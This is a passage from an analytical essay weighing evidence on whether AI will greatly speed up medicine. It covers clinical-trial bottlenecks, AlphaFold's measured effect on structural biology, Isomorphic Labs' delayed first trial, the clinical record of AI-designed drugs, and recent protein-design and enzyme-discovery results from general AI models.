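One way to shorten trials is to accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts whether patients will benefit. In osteoporosis, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to qualify bone density for this purpose. She found that the obstacles were institutional rather than scientific. Different companies held the trial data, few people had a reason to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and opaque.

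Surrogates also affect where companies invest. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA relied on short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. If trials stay slow while AI makes drug design cheap, companies may invest heavily in diseases with quick endpoints and neglect the rest.

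Early trials could start sooner too. In the United States, a company usually needs to file an application with the FDA before its first human trial, and an ethics board also reviews the plan. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. Teslo says Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders.

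Amodei agrees with much of this. He thinks bureaucracy delays trials unnecessarily, and points out that regulators already have a faster track for drugs with strong effects. He also suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. But governments would have to agree to such changes, and they could make many of them today, since a system like Australia's doesn't depend on AI.

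The FDA has made several changes since 2025:

- In May 2025 it began using AI in its own reviews. It also issued guidance that year for companies that use AI in drug development.
- In June 2025 it announced a voucher programme that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months.
- In December 2025 it qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps researchers assess liver disease in trials.

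Cutting a regulatory review from 9.9 months to two would save about eight months, or 5 percent of the 13-year drug development process. AIM-NASH should make it easier to measure changes in the liver, but patients still have to take the drug long enough for those changes to occur. Neither improvement comes close to reducing clinical trials from eight years to one.

### How many attempts fit into a decade

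Amodei's remaining reply is that companies can develop many drugs at once. He thinks trials of about a year, "massive parallelization" and "a few tries" at each problem would be enough to transform medicine in 5 to 10 years. This is a good answer to critics who assume that medicine as a whole can advance only as fast as a single drug is developed.

But serial dependence limits trials too, whenever researchers need the results of one drug to design the next. Ten one-year rounds of testing fit in a decade, but only one eight-year round does. Real programmes do somewhat better, since a team can learn from a failed Phase II trial without waiting for Phase III. Still, at today's pace, most of a decade's drugs would reach patients near its end, leaving researchers little time to learn from how they worked. Amodei's timetable therefore depends heavily on one-year trials, and his argument for them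 is plausible only for drugs with large effects that appear quickly.

Parallel trials also compete for patients and money. A hundred trials the size of those for osteoporosis would need 1 million to 1.6 million volunteers and cost $50 billion to $100 billion.

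## What has happened since AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and its first large batch of predicted structures in July 2021. Since then, AlphaFold has made some experiments easier and drawn biologists towards proteins they used to neglect. It has had no visible effect on the supply of new medicines, though it is early to expect one. General AI models have also begun to produce biological results.

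### Research on proteins

OpenAI's figure of 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures comes from a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. The study, summarised by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, traced AlphaFold's influence through 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the work, which the Innovation Growth Lab describes as independent.

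In its full report, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) counted scientists as AlphaFold users from the first time they cited it. It matched them with non-users who had similar locations, fields, past output and citations, and compared how each group's output changed after the users' first citation. This method accounts for fixed differences between the groups, such as one having always been more productive, but not for differences that arise at the same time as adoption. For example, if a laboratory won a large grant, then started using AlphaFold and hired three more crystallographers in the same year, the estimated effect of AlphaFold would include the extra structures. The matching also worked less well for laboratories than for individual researchers, and many people cite a tool without relying on it.

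The other effects were smaller or less consistent. Researchers who built on AlphaFold published only 2.5 percent more papers. Their papers were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, a result that Google DeepMind (2025) has publicised. But the study found no significant increase in clinical citations for the researchers or their laboratories. Its definition of a clinical article also includes observational studies and work on human specimens, so a citation in one doesn't mean that a new treatment will follow.

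The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the experimental structures that scientists across the field deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits barely changed after AlphaFold's release.

The two results are compatible if AlphaFold users are a minority. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. If the scientists who deposited them produced 47 percent more structures than they otherwise would have, the field's total would rise by only about 7 percent, which would be easy to miss.

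Scientists still spend months measuring protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts in minutes. Some may prefer the work they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached.

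AlphaFold has made it easier to determine protein structures experimentally, especially for unfamiliar proteins. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually interpret their data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusting it to fit. This used to be much harder for proteins unlike any already solved, but researchers can now start from a predicted structure. By early 2024, among researchers who used this method on such proteins and reported their starting structure, more than half had used an AlphaFold prediction.

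Hill and Stein then tested whether AlphaFold had affected biology more widely. Only about 8 percent of the roughly 550,000 well-catalogued proteins they studied already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little for those proteins, but it gave the rest their first predicted structure. Hill and Stein found that basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Since the figure is relative, some of the change could reflect scientists moving away from proteins that already had structures rather than doing more research overall.

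The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, helped her team guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises the egg. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

Sun and colleagues found a similar shift among structural biologists. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of their work devoted to novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicted with high confidence, which makes a coincidence less likely.

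Hill and Stein found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins in early drug research by 2024. They looked at published experiments that test whether potential drugs bind to a protein. Their margins of error were wide, and drug companies keep much of this work private, so they could have missed a shift. They favor the explanation that researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before it is worth trying to make a drug for it. The extra basic research may eventually supply that knowledge.

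These studies give the AI leaders moderately strong evidence that a good prediction tool can help a whole field, but much weaker evidence of a large speed-up. Even if AlphaFold caused the entire 45 to 49 percent increase, its users' output from one kind of experiment would have grown to about one and a half times what it was, whereas Amodei expects all of biology to move ten times faster.

### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

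Isomorphic Labs is the most direct test of whether AlphaFold can speed up drug design, because Hassabis founded it in 2021 to do that. Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) reports that in January he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. "That's the plan," he said. In July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said it was hiring staff for trials and "getting very close" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*).

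Isomorphic Labs had not started a clinical trial by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Hassabis gave a new target of the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported him as saying that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical tests, which the company had begun. This is hard to reconcile with Murdoch's earlier description of the next milestone as "starting to put these things into human beings".

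In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published results for its drug design engine, IsoDDE, which it presents as an advance on AlphaFold 3. The company acknowledged that understanding the structures of biological molecules had not been enough to design drugs on a computer, and that AlphaFold 3 could perform poorly on molecules unlike those in its training data. This last weakness mattered most, because a new drug often has to work on an unfamiliar protein.

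On the hardest cases in one test, IsoDDE correctly predicted how a small molecule sits on a protein about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for more familiar structures. Isomorphic Labs also says IsoDDE predicts how tightly a molecule will bind more accurately than the best physics-based methods, and much more cheaply. These advances are useful for chemists deciding which compounds to make, but they don't show whether blocking the target protein will help a patient.

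Investors still backed the company, which announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, bringing its total to more than $7.7 billion. In the announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and said its first programmes were heading "towards clinical trials", but gave no date. It still had no drug in human trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). The company had about six weeks left to meet its revised target.

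A one-year delay is normal in the drug industry, and it is unfair to count all five years since 2021 as time spent on one drug, since the company had to build its software first. But the company has not yet shown publicly that it can take a drug from a chosen target to a finished design in months. When its first drug enters a trial, the most useful figure it could publish is how long the design took.

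### AI-designed drugs from other companies

Other companies have taken AI-designed drugs much further, but most of these drugs provide little evidence about AlphaFold. IntuitionLabs' *Isomorphic Labs & AlphaFold* notes that most of these efforts used other kinds of AI, especially programs that generate new molecules.

Few AI drugs have reached trials, but those that have tend to do better than usual in Phase I, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded. The usual rates are about 70 percent in Phase I and 33 percent in Phase II, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

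The difference in Phase I is plausible, because AI can help chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly. Phase II is a better test of whether researchers chose the right target, and ten drugs are too few to show an advantage there. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 70 percent.

The most closely watched Phase II result is for rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, researchers measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging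 because patients with this disease usually get steadily worse, but the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and its groups were very small.

Both sides can cite the history of the drug rentosertib. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the compound, which is fast. But it chose the compound in February 2021, and the results of the small Phase II trial were published more than four years later. AlphaFold 2 contributed little to the early speed, because DeepMind released it five months after Insilico chose the compound.

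Insilico did use AlphaFold in a separate project on CDK20, a protein involved in liver cancer. No one had determined the protein's structure experimentally, so Feng Ren and colleagues started from AlphaFold's prediction, as they describe in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023). Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, they found a molecule that bound the protein. It bound weakly, but a second round produced one that bound about 16 times more tightly. This is good evidence for the narrow claim that AlphaFold can speed up the search for a starting compound. Chemists would still have to turn that compound into something safe and effective enough to test on people.

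Some projects have failed too. Bilodeau describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, stopped work on a treatment for abnormal blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had beaten placebo in Phase III trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027, and no AI-designed drug had won full approval by October 2026. Whether approval would make zasocitinib the first AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

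Total approvals haven't risen either. The FDA's main drug centre approved 59 new drugs in 2018, 48 in 2019 and 53 in 2020, an average of about 53 a year. From 2021 to 2025 it approved 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46, an average of about 48. These figures are almost no evidence of AlphaFold's effect, because companies began work on nearly all of these drugs long before 2021.

The clinical record so far supports the critics fairly strongly. The fastest AI projects have saved time before human testing, but then spent years in trials, as other drug projects do. This record is much weaker evidence about what will happen by 2036, since drugs designed with AlphaFold's help have barely had time to reach patients.

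### General AI models in the laboratory

Amodei's forecast depends less on tools like AlphaFold than on his "virtual biologist", a general AI that could run a whole research programme. John Jumper, who co-developed AlphaFold, left DeepMind in June 2026 for Anthropic, which builds general models. His move is weak evidence about where the science is going, but two results from that autumn provide more direct evidence.

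In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding, across five targets. Specialised models still helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

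For comparison, DeepMind reported in 2024 that 9 to 88 percent of the designs from AlphaProteo, its specialised system, bound their targets, depending on the target. The two companies ran different tests, so the results can't be used to rank the systems. Still, a general model with some specialist help has reached the lower end of that range, which is impressive for a system not built to design proteins. Binding is fairly quick to check in a laboratory, so protein design is one of the parts of biology where AI should improve fastest. A protein that binds its target is an early step towards a medicine, roughly the stage Insilico's CDK20 project had reached.

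Anthropic's September result, the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Claude found, is closer to the kind of discovery Amodei bases his forecast on. But its function is unknown, which puts it roughly where CRISPR was in the late 1980s, about 25 years before researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. Finding the CRISPR pattern was a small part of the work that led to that tool. Most unexplained systems turn out to be less useful than CRISPR, so this one may never become a tool.

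Both results support Amodei's view that general AI can contribute ideas to biology as well as analyse data, but only weakly so far, because neither shows an AI carrying a project from the first idea to a working tool or treatment. Claude's enzyme system offers a fairly clean test. If AI helps researchers establish its function and put it to use within two or three years, that would be much better evidence for a compressed century than anything AlphaFold has provided.
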